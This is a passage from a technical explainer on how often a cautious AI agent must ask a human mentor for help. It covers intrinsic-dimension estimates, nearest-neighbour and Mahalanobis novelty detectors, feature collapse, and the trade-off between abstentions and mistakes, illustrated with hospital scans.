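| 20 | 10²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁵ years | 0.50 |
| 40 | 10⁴⁰ | 5 × 10³⁵ years | 0.71 |

With k = 5, the rule is practical for a hospital that can spend a long time collecting answers. With k = 40, the number of questions has about a million fewer digits than it does for pixels, but it is still far too large to be practical. A million answers would only be enough for cells that span 71% of the range of every coordinate, so an input could count as familiar even if it differed from the answered case by nearly that much in every coordinate.

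The guarantees for agents with mentors improve similarly. The 2025 theorem of Plaut and colleagues depends on n through the number of balls needed to cover the inputs, so k could replace n if the designer knew k and set the threshold accordingly. Ignoring constants again, the query rate after a million steps would be 32% for k = 5, 72% for k = 20 and 85% for k = 40. The 2024 version is harder to adapt because it requires inputs that are smooth relative to a uniform distribution over the whole space, and inputs confined to a thin surface can't meet that condition. The 2025 version allows any fixed reference distribution, including one on the surface.

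### A method that adapts without knowing k

Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, proved that a very simple learning method benefits from a low k automatically. Nearest-neighbour regression predicts a value for a new input, such as a patient's risk, by averaging the recorded values of the m most similar of N examples. The prediction has two sources of error:

- The recorded values are noisy. Averaging m of them leaves a squared error of about 1/m.
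- The neighbours are different inputs. If the true value changes by at most λ per unit of distance and the m-th neighbour is at distance R, this adds a squared error of at most λ²R².

If the data vary in k ways, the share of examples within distance R is roughly proportional to Rᵏ, so R is about (m/N)^(1/k). Ignoring constants, the two errors balance when m is about N^(2/(2+k)), and the squared error is then about

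N^(−2/(2+k))

The averaging does not use k, but neighbours are closer when the data vary in fewer ways. Kpotufe gives a rule for choosing m separately for each input. It compares 1/m, scaled for noise, with the squared distance to the m-th neighbour. The rule nearly achieves the best possible rate, even if k differs from region to region. Kpotufe also proves that no method can guarantee a faster rate if λ is all that is known about the target.

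Even that best possible rate is slow when k is large. Halving the typical error takes 128 times as many examples if k is 5 and over four trillion times as many if k is 40.

The ambient dimension n also still has some effect. *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) proves a rate for manifolds with the intrinsic dimension k in the exponent, but the theorem requires the number of neighbours to exceed 256 · n, times logarithmic factors. For X-rays with a million pixels and 95% confidence, this requires averaging over more than 100 billion neighbours.

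These results assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, but an agent can't count on its inputs being like that. *Locally-Adaptive Nonparametric Online Learning* (Kuzborskij and Cesa-Bianchi, 2020) proves bounds that adapt to the local dimension of an arbitrary sequence of inputs. But its learner sees the correct value after every prediction, so the bounds don't show how often an agent would have to ask.

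### Estimating k from neighbour distances

Because the number of neighbours within distance R grows as Rᵏ, distances reveal k. Doubling R doubles the number of neighbours when k is 1 and multiplies it by 1,024 when k is 10. When k is large, most of an input's neighbours are therefore almost as far away as the farthest of them. The most widely used estimator, which Levina and Bickel introduced in 2004, measures how strong this effect is. If Tⱼ is the distance from an input to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from m neighbours is

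k ≈ 1 / (average of log(Tₘ / Tⱼ) for j = 1 to m − 1)

Block, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Using Wasserstein Distances*, give a simple justification for this estimate. For a random point in a k-dimensional ball of radius R, the logarithm of the ratio of R to the point's distance from the centre averages exactly 1/k. If the m-th neighbour is 5% farther away than the others, the estimated dimension is about 20, and if it is 2.5% farther away, about 40. A small error in these ratios can change the implied number of questions by a factor of 10²⁰.

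*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to standard image collections, using 3 to 20 neighbours. It estimated k at 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images contained 150,528 numbers each.

They also found that a neural network needs more data when k is larger. They made pictures of two dog breeds with an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. When they let more of the random numbers vary, a classifier needed more examples to reach the same accuracy. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side made little difference.

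But Pope and colleagues' own checks suggest that the estimates are too low when k is large. For pictures generated by varying 8 inputs, the estimate from 20 neighbours was about 12. It was 28 for 32 inputs, and about 32 for both 64 and 128 inputs. The generator may have ignored some inputs, so the number of inputs varied is only an upper limit on the true k. In a clearer test, they added random noise with 2,560 independent dimensions to CIFAR-10 images, and the estimates were between 136 and 197.

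The choice of estimator matters even more. For the original CIFAR-10 images, four methods estimated the intrinsic dimension at 7, 11, 21 and 96. Pope and colleagues trust the 21 most, because the other three methods did badly on generated images. With cells of side 0.1, the number of questions would range from 10⁷ to 10⁹⁶, depending on the estimate.

More data would help, but the guarantee that Block and colleagues prove for their estimator requires an amount of data that grows exponentially with k, and they think this is probably unavoidable. A designer who wants to confirm that k is 40 faces much the same problem as an agent that tries to cover 40 dimensions, although the designer's examples don't need answers from a mentor.

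### Estimates for language models

Each layer of a language model represents a text as a long vector of numbers, and an agent built on such a model could use these vectors to measure novelty. Published estimates of k for these vectors are also low. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports estimates mostly between 5 and 38 for models whose vectors contain 768 to 4,096 numbers. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the highest estimate across layers was between 19 and 22 in each of the six models it examined. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) found estimates far below the vector length on ordinary text, with a peak in the middle layers.

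Schulte and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that such figures are not intrinsic dimensions. Each layer can stretch distances only by a limited factor, so it can't increase the intrinsic dimension. Yet the estimates rise in the early layers, so they can't be tracking the true value, even allowing for a constant bias. Strictly speaking, the true value for a language model is zero, because there are only finitely many texts of a given length and a finite set of points has dimension zero.

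An agent can need many questions even when the intrinsic dimension is zero. Intrinsic dimension describes how the covering number grows as r shrinks towards zero, but the agent's threshold is fixed. A finite set of texts has dimension zero, yet it can contain an enormous number of texts that are all farther apart than that threshold.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension also depend on the scale of measurement. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared a model's vectors for nouns and prepositions in context, using 128 neighbours. Nouns had the higher estimate when the sample contained over 2,600 different nouns and about 43 prepositions, but prepositions had the higher estimate when it contained 25 different words of each type and 400 examples per word. With the smaller vocabulary, the 128 nearest neighbours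 were mostly other uses of the same word, so the estimate reflected how one word varies with context. With the larger vocabulary, the neighbours had to include other words.

For images, noise sets a lower limit on the useful scale. Block and colleagues note that if data lie only near a manifold, any estimator that converges to the truth will eventually return the full ambient dimension. Suppose each pixel of a million-pixel X-ray carries independent noise with a standard deviation of one grey level. Two exposures of the same patient in the same position are then about 1,400 apart. With a threshold below that, the agent would ask about the second exposure even if it had just asked about the first. A low k can help only at larger thresholds, where local generalization permits a larger loss from each mistake.

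### Inputs that leave the familiar set

These estimates all describe data already collected, but the agent most needs the rule for inputs unlike those data. If k is 20, a million-pixel image can depart from the familiar surface in almost a million independent directions, and covering the surface gives the agent no answers for images off it.

If the agent measures distances in the full space, it will ask about any input farther than r from the surface, since every stored case on the surface is more than r away. It should ask about these inputs, but low intrinsic dimension no longer limits how many questions it asks. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar and never resemble one another, the agent will ask about at least 1% of inputs, however well it knows the other 99%.

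The results on adaptation help little with rare inputs. Kpotufe's guarantee for the rule that chooses m applies only if some neighbourhood of the input contains enough of the data and has a low dimension at every smaller scale. With a million examples, the neighbourhood must contain more than 6% of the distribution. An input off the familiar surface fails this condition because small balls around it contain no data.

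In an open environment, k can grow. Pope and colleagues demonstrated this with images of letters in various fonts. As they added up to four kinds of change (scaling, shifting, rotating and slanting), their estimate of k from five neighbours rose from 3.2 to 9.4. In a hospital, a new type of scanner setting or a new implant could also raise k. A new factor with ten distinguishable levels that combines freely with the existing factors multiplies the number of cells by ten. Two such factors would raise the number of questions from 100,000 to ten million, and the time a doctor would need to answer them from 5.5 years to about 550 years.

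New inputs sometimes add to the number of questions instead of multiplying it. If a new clinic's scans form a separate surface with k = 5, covering it adds another 100,000 questions and leaves the old answers valid. Schulte and Rügamer cite evidence that common image collections consist of several separate surfaces rather than one. The number of questions therefore depends on whether new factors combine with old ones or come in separate groups, which an estimate of k from past data can't predict.

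### Starting with cases that already have answers

A hospital could follow Plaut and colleagues' suggestion of starting data by loading its archive into the agent's store. The agent would then ask only about scans that don't resemble any archived case with the same action. It could also use the archive to discard bad policies before it starts work, which might reduce the number of random checks.

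The earlier limit for unevenly distributed inputs also applies to an archive. If there are C cells and the archive contains m independent cases from the same source as the new ones, the chance that the next case falls in an empty cell is at most about 0.37 · C/m. For k = 5 and an archive of ten million cases, that is 0.37%. For k = 20, the limit is far above 100%, so it is uninformative. An archive could still cover most new cases if they cluster in a small part of the 20-dimensional surface. The hospital could check its archive's coverage by setting aside some recent scans and counting how many have a close match in the archive.

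An archive makes the answers much easier to get, because doctors have already given them in the course of their work, but it doesn't change the exponent. The archived decisions must also be usable as a mentor's answers. The proofs assume a mentor with one fixed policy, while an archive may combine the decisions of many doctors who would have treated the same scan differently. Images without recorded decisions could help an agent recognise which kinds of scan are common, but not what to do about them.

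Suppose a hospital reads 1,000 scans a day and its archive covers 95% of them. The agent then asks about 50 scans a day, which one doctor can answer. If the remaining 5% come from a fixed region with k = 5, the doctor can cover that region with 100,000 answers in about five and a half years, or sooner if the same kinds of case keep recurring. If each of those scans is unfamiliar in a different way, the agent will still be asking about 50 scans a day decades later.

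## Measuring novelty in a network's learned features

The number of scans that look unfamiliar depends on the space in which the agent measures distance. If it measures distance between pixel values, a slight change in exposure can matter more than a nodule. Many detectors therefore measure novelty in the features of a network already trained to classify the images.

A trained network turns an image's pixels into a series of internal vectors, one for each layer. Novelty detectors usually use the last vector before the output, which contains a few hundred to a few thousand numbers called features. The space of these vectors is called the feature space. Training a network to find tumours rewards it for responding to the shape and density of a spot, but not to the image's exposure.

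Most of these detectors follow the same steps:

1. Pass the familiar images through the network and store their feature vectors, or a statistical summary of them.
2. Pass the new image through the same network.
3. Compute a novelty score from the distance between its feature vector and the stored ones.
4. Flag the image if the score exceeds a threshold, usually one that 5% of familiar images exceed.

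Researchers often compare detectors by the share of unfamiliar images that stay below this threshold, called the miss rate here. At a miss rate of 30%, an agent would act without asking on 30% of unfamiliar inputs and ask about 5% of familiar ones. A detector that guessed at random would have a miss rate of 95%.

### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) uses the distance to the k-th nearest stored vector as the novelty score. Here k is a number of neighbours, not the intrinsic dimension. With k above 1, a single odd stored image can't make everything around it look familiar.

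One method divides each feature vector by its length before measuring distances, because familiar images tend to produce longer vectors. Suppose a familiar image and its nearest neighbour both have vectors of length 20, at an angle of 30 degrees. They are 10.4 apart. An unfamiliar image has a vector of length 5, and its nearest neighbour has one of length 8, at an angle of 60 degrees. They are 7 apart, so the unfamiliar image looks more familiar. After the division, the distances are 0.52 for the familiar image and 1 for the unfamiliar one, so the unfamiliar image is correctly ranked as less familiar. In a test on ImageNet, this step lowered the average miss rate by 61 percentage points.

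The method suits a hospital with an archive better than an agent with an empty store. If k is 50, as in the CIFAR-10 tests, a region becomes familiar only once the store holds 50 cases from it. The ImageNet tests used a k of 1,000. Searching a random 1% of the stored ImageNet images, about ten per class, with k reduced to 10, raised the miss rate only from 38.5% to 39.2%. But ten labelled images per class would not have been enough to build the detector, because the network had learned its features from about a thousand per class.

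### The Mahalanobis distance

An older score compares the new vector with the average of each known class. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, define it in terms of the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each feature normally varies. As a novelty score, it is

minⱼ (f(x) − μⱼ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μⱼ)

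Here f(x) is the feature vector of input x, and μⱼ is the average feature vector of class j. The matrix Σ describes how much the features vary within classes and how they vary together. The minimum selects the closest class, so an input scores high only if it is far from every class.

If the features are uncorrelated, the formula divides each difference by that feature's usual spread, squares the results and adds them up. For example, when one feature has a usual spread of 10 and another has a usual spread of 1, a difference of 5 adds 0.25 to the score in the first feature and 25 in the second.

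Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for each feature's usual spread, helps when a feature that rarely varies suddenly changes, but distance concentration remains a problem. With 2,048 normally distributed features, a single feature has to depart from its mean by about 11 times its usual spread to raise the squared distance by two of that score's standard deviations.

Lee and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis score on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The network's own confidence missed 67.5% of the house numbers, and the basic Mahalanobis score missed 45.5%. The miss rate fell to 3.6% when they also shifted each image slightly towards its closest class and combined scores from several layers. Earlier layers often separated unfamiliar images better than the last layer.

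The basic score did much worse on ImageNet. The table gives average miss rates from Sun and colleagues' comparison. Contrastive training teaches a network to place images of the same class close together and those of different classes far apart.

| Familiar images and training | Mahalanobis | k-th neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 38% | 29% |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | 17% | 11% |
| ImageNet, standard | 87% | 55% |
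| ImageNet, contrastive | 63% | 38% |

Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the Mahalanobis score's assumption that each class follows a normal distribution. Their features failed a statistical test of that assumption. The length of the vectors also contributed to the problem. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) divides each vector by its length before computing the Mahalanobis score, and reports that this version beat the nearest-neighbour score in every case it considered.

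### Keeping only the relevant features

If irrelevant features blur the distances, a designer can train the network to rely on fewer of them. In the subspace nearest-neighbour method of Ghosal and colleagues, the network computes its score for a class as follows:

1. Multiply each feature by its weight for that class, which gives the feature's contribution.
2. Keep only the largest contributions, for instance the top quarter.
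3. Add them up to get the score for the class.

Training then proceeds as usual, except that the network has to recognise each class from a small set of features, which can differ between classes. To judge a new image, the detector still measures the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour using the whole feature vector, but training has changed what the vector contains.

With CIFAR-100 as the familiar images, keeping only the most relevant features for each class lowered the average miss rate from 47% to 31% without making the network less accurate. Choosing features at random gave 42%, and choosing the least relevant ones gave 64%. Keeping about 86 of the network's 342 features per class worked best. Detection got worse with only about 17, which Ghosal and colleagues attribute to the loss of information needed to separate familiar from unfamiliar images.

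The method selects features by their relevance to the known classes, because those are the only classes the designer has. A feature that would reveal a new kind of input may be irrelevant to all of them.

### When the network discards what is new

Suppose a hospital trains a network to find tumours in scans from a single scanner. If the network's learned features omit everything that identifies the scanner, scans from a new machine may get feature vectors similar to those of familiar scans. Changing the distance measure or the threshold can't help, because two scans with the same feature vector get the same novelty score. This loss of distinguishing information is called feature collapse.

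Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, give a theoretical reason to expect it. They divide an input into class features, which determine the label, and domain features, which show what general kind of image it is. They assume that the two are independent and that all training images come from one domain, such as chest X-rays. Let y be the label and z the network's internal vector. An idealised form of training minimises

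I(x; z) − β · I(z; y)

where I measures how much information one quantity carries about another, and β sets how much predicting the label matters. Information about domain features raises the first term and doesn't help predict the label. The best z therefore contains none of it.

Real training doesn't compress this thoroughly, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem also doesn't establish how a network will treat a feature that never varies in training. For example, if every training scan comes from the same machine, the machine's identity carries no information in the training data, whatever the network does. Finding out how the network responds to scans from another machine then requires an experiment.

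They found partial collapse in their experiments. In one, they trained networks on microscope images of colon tissue, leaving out a third of the classes, then tested detectors on the missing classes and on eight collections of unrelated images, including chest X-rays and handwritten digits. The table gives miss rates for detection by distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, measured in different feature spaces.

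| Features used | Chest X-rays | Digits | All eight collections | Missing colon classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on colon images | 12% | 27% | 13% | 40% |
| General network, not retrained | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| Both, one after the other | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 42% |

The general network in the second row is DINOv2, which learned from a huge, varied collection of unlabelled images. It almost never confused a chest X-ray with colon tissue, but it was much worse at detecting a new class of colon image. The specialised network was better at detecting the new class but worse at telling chest X-rays from colon tissue. Other scores based on the specialised network were less predictable. One missed 41% of the chest X-rays. Another, the network's plain confidence, missed only 3% of them but missed 96% of a collection of surface textures, about as many as random guessing would miss.

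Yang and colleagues therefore use both networks. They first use the general one to flag any image that is farther from its 50th-nearest neighbour than 99% of the training images are from theirs, then use the specialised one to check the rest. The first step adds about one false alarm per hundred familiar images. The method works less well if the training set contains odd images, because they raise the first threshold. On a collection of rock photographs that included a marble countertop, the combined method still missed 52% of images from other domains.

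Retraining a general network for a narrow task can undo its advantage. When Yang and colleagues retrained DINOv2 on ten narrow collections, its average miss rate on images from other domains rose from 1% to 25%. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that retraining DINOv2 even on ImageNet, which is far more varied, made detection worse on three of four test collections.

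A new scanner is a subtler change than a switch from colon tissue to chest X-rays. A general network's features might reflect the new scanner but could still leave out a small nodule, as happened in Muthyala and colleagues' tests.

### Forcing the network to preserve distances

Another approach is to limit how much a network can shrink the distance between two inputs. Many networks consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If the correction changes by at most c per unit of distance, and c is less than 1, then for any two inputs

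(1 − c) · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≤ (1 + c) · ‖x − x′‖

Spectral normalization enforces this limit by finding the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch a vector and scaling the weights down until that factor is small enough. A block then can't map two different inputs to the same vector.

The guarantee weakens quickly with each added block. With ten blocks and c = 0.5, a distance can shrink to about a thousandth of its original size or grow 58-fold, so two pairs of inputs that started equally far apart could end up at distances that differ by a factor of 59,000. Spectral normalization therefore prevents complete collapse but doesn't ensure that distances stay meaningful.

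A network that compresses its input can't preserve every difference between inputs. No continuous function can map a million freely varying numbers to 512 without mapping some different inputs to the same output. A continuous function could keep all inputs distinct if they lay on a surface with an intrinsic dimension of 20, but unfamiliar inputs may lie off that surface.

If a network preserved pixel distances exactly, a slight change in exposure would still move an image farther than a nodule would, so the agent would gain nothing by using the network's features instead of the pixels. Useful features have to shrink the distances due to changes like exposure while keeping those due to nodules, which requires the designer to know which changes matter.

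### Far, unsure and new

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on classifiers do not test whether an input came from a different source, which is a deeper problem than poor distance measures. Feature-based scores measure how far an input is from the training data in feature space, while output-based scores measure the uncertainty in the network's prediction among the known labels.

A new input can lie close to the training data in a network's feature space. In one experiment, a network trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, with about 95% accuracy, was tested on pictures of dogs. Its training had never required it to tell dogs from cats, and the feature vectors of the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 of random guessing.

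Li and colleagues also measured how much of a detector's error comes from missing information. For several networks trained on ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar feature vectors, using labelled examples of both, which no real detector has. Even this classifier made errors on difficult collections, and they call these errors irreducible. That is a little too strong, since a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one can't, and earlier layers may contain information that the last one has lost.

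Much of the remaining error came from features irrelevant to the unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues used examples of those images to find a smaller set of directions in feature space, and computed the Mahalanobis score in those directions alone. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so a designer who doesn't know what kind of novelty to expect can't know which directions to keep.

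A network can be uncertain about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the network is rightly unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with images of unknown classes, the AUROC of uncertainty scores was around 0.6. An agent using such a score would ask about many familiar images. The network was also confident about many unfamiliar images. Its confidence on photographs of striped surfaces looked just like that on familiar images. Across 14 networks and three collections of unfamiliar images, the most common confidence score had an average miss rate of 66.5%.

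Li and colleagues found the same with text, using a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was 96% accurate on familiar kinds of text. On sentence pairs based on image captions, all four uncertainty scores had a miss rate of at least 95%, which is no better than chance.

Tests of several proposed remedies gave mixed results. Adding a feature score to a confidence score helped with some networks and datasets, but not consistently. Adding a class for "anything else" worked only when its training examples resembled the unfamiliar inputs that came later. In one test, the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the added class contained cups and skyscrapers. The network put bottles and cans in the added class, but not reliably hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

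Outlier exposure, which trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on a broad set of outliers, improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%. An agent trained this way would make more mistakes, or ask more questions, on inputs it could otherwise have handled.

### What more data and larger models change

Larger networks trained on more varied data learn more features, so they are more likely to have one that distinguishes a new input. Li and colleagues compared 12 networks on images from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. The confidence score's miss rate was 83% for one of the smallest networks and 56% for the largest version of DINOv2. Even with that DINOv2 network's features, their linear classifier had an error (1 minus AUROC) of more than 5%, and no practical detector they tried did as well.

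Some of the progress came from broader training data. In a wider comparison of 54 networks, the best ones had a sudden advantage on these unknown classes because they had trained on a larger version of ImageNet that contained the supposedly unfamiliar images. Broad training helps if it covers what the agent will later meet, but such a test can't show how well the agent would notice something missing from its training set.

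By September 2026, detectors worked well on some benchmarks and poorly on others. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on eight networks trained or adapted to recognise ImageNet's classes. The table gives the most accurate network's miss rates with the best detector for each collection.

| Unfamiliar images | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| Objects that researchers checked one by one (NINCO) | 16.9% |
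| Surface textures | 21.2% |
| Hardest of the older collections | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

Some of the older figures are too high because those collections include images that show a known class. All the figures are also optimistic in one respect, since a designer wouldn't know in advance which of the 21 detectors to use.

The new collection in the last row consists of 655 images from ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use to check trained networks. Each had been labelled as a known class, but annotators found that it showed something else. One showed a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. More than half the images show a close relative of the class on the original label. These images are unusually hard, so 65% is not a typical miss rate. But an agent is also most likely to treat unfamiliar things as familiar when they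 resemble things it knows.

Larger networks helped only moderately. The lowest miss rate on this collection was 80% for a network with 26 million parameters and 64% for the largest network, DINOv3, a 6.7-billion-parameter successor of DINOv2. For six of the eight networks, the best detector was a version of the Mahalanobis score that first divides each vector by its length.

If the detector had the same error rates on scans as on these photographs, a hospital with 10 unfamiliar scans among 1,000 would get about 50 false alarms. The detector would catch about eight of the unfamiliar scans at the miss rate for NINCO, and three or four at the miss rate for the new collection.

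Models that match images with words detected unfamiliar images somewhat better when they had names for things outside the known classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model to list 20 close relatives of each known class, and their detector flagged an image if it matched these names better than the known ones. With the best model, this lowered the miss rate from 72% to 51%. Supplying the correct names of the unfamiliar things lowered it to 6%.

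The features therefore contained enough information to separate nearly all the images, but the detector had to be told what to look for. This agrees with Li and colleagues' result on irrelevant features. Supplying the correct names also changes the task, because recognising a Denison barb by name is different from noticing something nobody expected.

### When a missed shift does no harm

An agent doesn't need to catch every difference between new inputs and old ones. Li and colleagues distinguish between inputs from new classes, for which the network has no correct label, and familiar things that look different. For noisy images or scans from another hospital, they argue it may be better to make the network work well than to have it flag the change. Designers build networks to give the same answer when an image shifts or its brightness changes, which makes the answer less useful for detecting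 those changes.

Their language example can be read this way. The sentence pairs from image captions have the same three possible labels as the training data. If the model labels them correctly, an agent that acts without asking loses nothing. Bennett and colleagues' liver program was similar because it worked well on scans from other sites.

Detectors also catch large changes relatively easily. They missed about 1% of plants in Rozumnyi and colleagues' tests, and the two-network method missed 0.2% of chest X-rays among colon images. A hospital could use such a detector to stop a program from reading the wrong kind of scan, even if the detector would miss a rare disease.

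A low novelty score doesn't show whether a change is harmless or dangerous. Suppose a new scanner adds a faint texture that doesn't affect the tumour network's features. The network's answer is still right, so a query would be a false alarm. Now suppose the scanner sharpens its images so strongly that small blood vessels look like nodules. The network then gives a healthy patient's scan the features of an ordinary nodule. In both cases, the scan's features look familiar, so the agent doesn't ask.

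### Fewer questions, at a price

An agent that measures novelty in a feature space needs to ask for help less often because the features ignore some differences between inputs. In the extreme case, a network could map every scan to one of two points, one for "tumour" and one for "no tumour". After receiving an answer for each point, the agent would never again ask about an input because it was novel, and it would have no protection against the network's mistakes.

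The features can ignore a difference between scans as long as local generalization still holds, meaning that scans with nearby feature vectors are about equally safe to treat in the same way. Suppose an agent uses five features, each between 0 and 1. If L is 1 and the agent accepts a loss of 0.1 from a mistake, asking once per cell of side 0.1 takes 100,000 questions. Adding a sixth feature that records the scanner's effect raises this to a million.

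Leaving that feature out could require far more questions. Suppose that without it, two scans that need different treatment are only 0.01 apart, and that treating one like the other lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 0.5. L must then be at least 50. To keep the loss at 0.1, the cells need a side of 0.002, and the agent has to ask roughly 3 × 10¹³ questions. If the two scans have exactly the same features, no value of L is large enough.

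The agent doesn't know L, so it wouldn't notice that the missing feature had raised L. It would keep its old threshold, ask its 100,000 questions and then treat the two scans alike, incurring five times the loss it was supposed to accept.

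## Asking when plausible hypotheses disagree

An agent can also decide when to ask without measuring distance. It keeps every rule that fits the mentor's answers so far and applies each one to the new input. If all the rules lead to the same answer, the agent acts on it; otherwise it asks the mentor.

Suppose the agent knows that a doctor orders follow-up for every nodule above some cutoff. The doctor has sent home a patient with a 4 mm nodule and ordered follow-up for a 6 mm one, so the cutoff lies between 4 and 6 mm. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) defines the version space as the set of rules that still fit the known cases, and the disagreement region as the set of inputs on which those rules differ. A 5 mm nodule is in the disagreement region, although it is only 1 mm from both known cases. A 25 mm nodule is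 19 mm from the nearest known case, but follow-up is required under every remaining rule, so the agent doesn't need to ask.

### A distant input that needs no question

In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) give an example with a linear rule. An agent travels through a network in which three known numbers describe each road. A road's cost is a weighted sum of its numbers, but the agent doesn't know the weights. It has taken a road described by (1, 1, 1), which cost 3, and a road described by (1, 0, 0), which cost 1. Subtracting the second from the first shows that a road described by (0, 1, 1) must cost 2, although the agent has never used it.

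By the same reasoning, a road described by (1000, 1000, 1000) must cost 3,000, even though it is far from anything the agent has tried. A road described by (1, 0, 0.1) is only 0.1 away from a known road, but it could cost any amount because the agent has never seen the third number change separately from the second.

If each input is a list of n numbers, the agent has to ask only when a new list is not a weighted sum of lists it already knows. That can happen at most n times, so 20 answers are enough for 20 dimensions, whereas asking once per cell of side 0.1 would take 10²⁰. If each answer is slightly off and the agent's own answers must be accurate to within ε, the bound rises to the order of n³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. For n = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is about 80 million.

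The agent can ask fewer questions only because it assumes that the rule is linear. If cost stopped rising in proportion to length for very long roads, the agent would still predict 3,000 for the distant road without asking, and it would be wrong.

### Never giving a wrong answer

Li, Littman and Walsh call their model KWIK, short for "knows what it knows". The learner is given a class of possible rules, one of which is correct, and the inputs may arrive in the worst possible order. For each input, the learner must either answer or say "I don't know". If it says "I don't know", it then sees the correct answer, possibly with noise. One answer that is off by more than ε makes the run a failure, and the chance of failure must stay below a chosen limit. The learner's performance is measured by the largest number of times it may have to say "I don't know".

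This suits an agent whose errors can't be repaired. The bound also holds for any sequence of inputs, so it applies even when the agent's actions influence its later inputs.

If there are H possible rules and the answers contain no noise, a learner that keeps the version space asks at most H − 1 questions, because each question eliminates at least one rule. Li, Littman and Walsh illustrate this with a bar, which we can suppose has 20 regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other customer is there to keep the peace. There are about a million possible groups of customers, and a learner that memorised the outcome for each group might have to ask about all of them. But there are only 380 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so 379 questions are enough.

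### One exception among 2ⁿ inputs

Even for some very simple classes of rules, a learner that is not allowed to be wrong needs exponentially many questions. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum consider rules that are true for exactly one string of n bits. There are 2ⁿ such rules, one for each string.

Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for exactly one n-bit string and "no" for all the others. A learner allowed one mistake can answer "no" every time until it is wrong, which reveals the string. If no mistakes are allowed, the learner must ask about every new string until it finds the right one, because any string it hasn't seen could be the exception. In the worst case, that takes 2ⁿ − 1 questions.

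If a patient record has 20 yes/no entries and the usual treatment is fatal for exactly one combination of them, an agent that had to rule out even one death might have to ask about 1,048,575 combinations. A doctor giving 50 answers a day would need 57 years to answer them all, or about 59,000 years if the record had 30 entries. The number of questions grows exponentially with the number of entries because each answer rules out only one possibility. This happens even though the agent never computes a distance and the class of rules has a VC dimension of only 1, since no rule is true for two combinations at once. As with cells, the agent only has to ask about combinations that occur, so the real number could be much smaller.

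The same happens with rules that are true only when every condition on some list holds. Li, Littman and Walsh note that a learner can find such a rule among n yes/no conditions with at most n + 1 mistakes, but may need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions if it must avoid all mistakes. For n = 40, that is at most 41 mistakes, compared with about a million questions.

Finding even a single cutoff can take many questions. If a scale has a million possible cutoffs and inputs arrive in increasing order, each new input could be the first above the cutoff, so the agent may have to ask 999,999 times. It could find the cutoff in 20 questions if it chose the inputs itself.

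Sayedi and colleagues show how much a few permitted mistakes help. Suppose the learner may make one mistake. For each input, it counts how many remaining rules answer "yes" and how many answer "no". If the smaller group contains fewer than √H rules, it goes with the majority, and otherwise it asks. Each question eliminates at least √H rules, so there can be at most √H questions before the mistake. The mistake leaves fewer than √H rules, which the learner can then sort out with fewer than √H further questions. With b permitted mistakes, a similar method needs at most

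(b + 1) · H^(1/(b+1))

questions. For a million rules, this gives:

| Mistakes allowed | Questions needed, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 |

In the last row, the learner always follows the majority, and each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules. Zhang and Chaudhuri later found the best possible trade-off for any class and an algorithm that achieves it.

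These methods are slow when H is large, because the learner has to evaluate every remaining rule. Balsubramani (2015) points out in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* that storing the version space can take exponential memory. With linear rules, the learner avoids this because it can solve a set of equations to find out whether all the remaining rules agree.

### A stream with strange inputs mixed in

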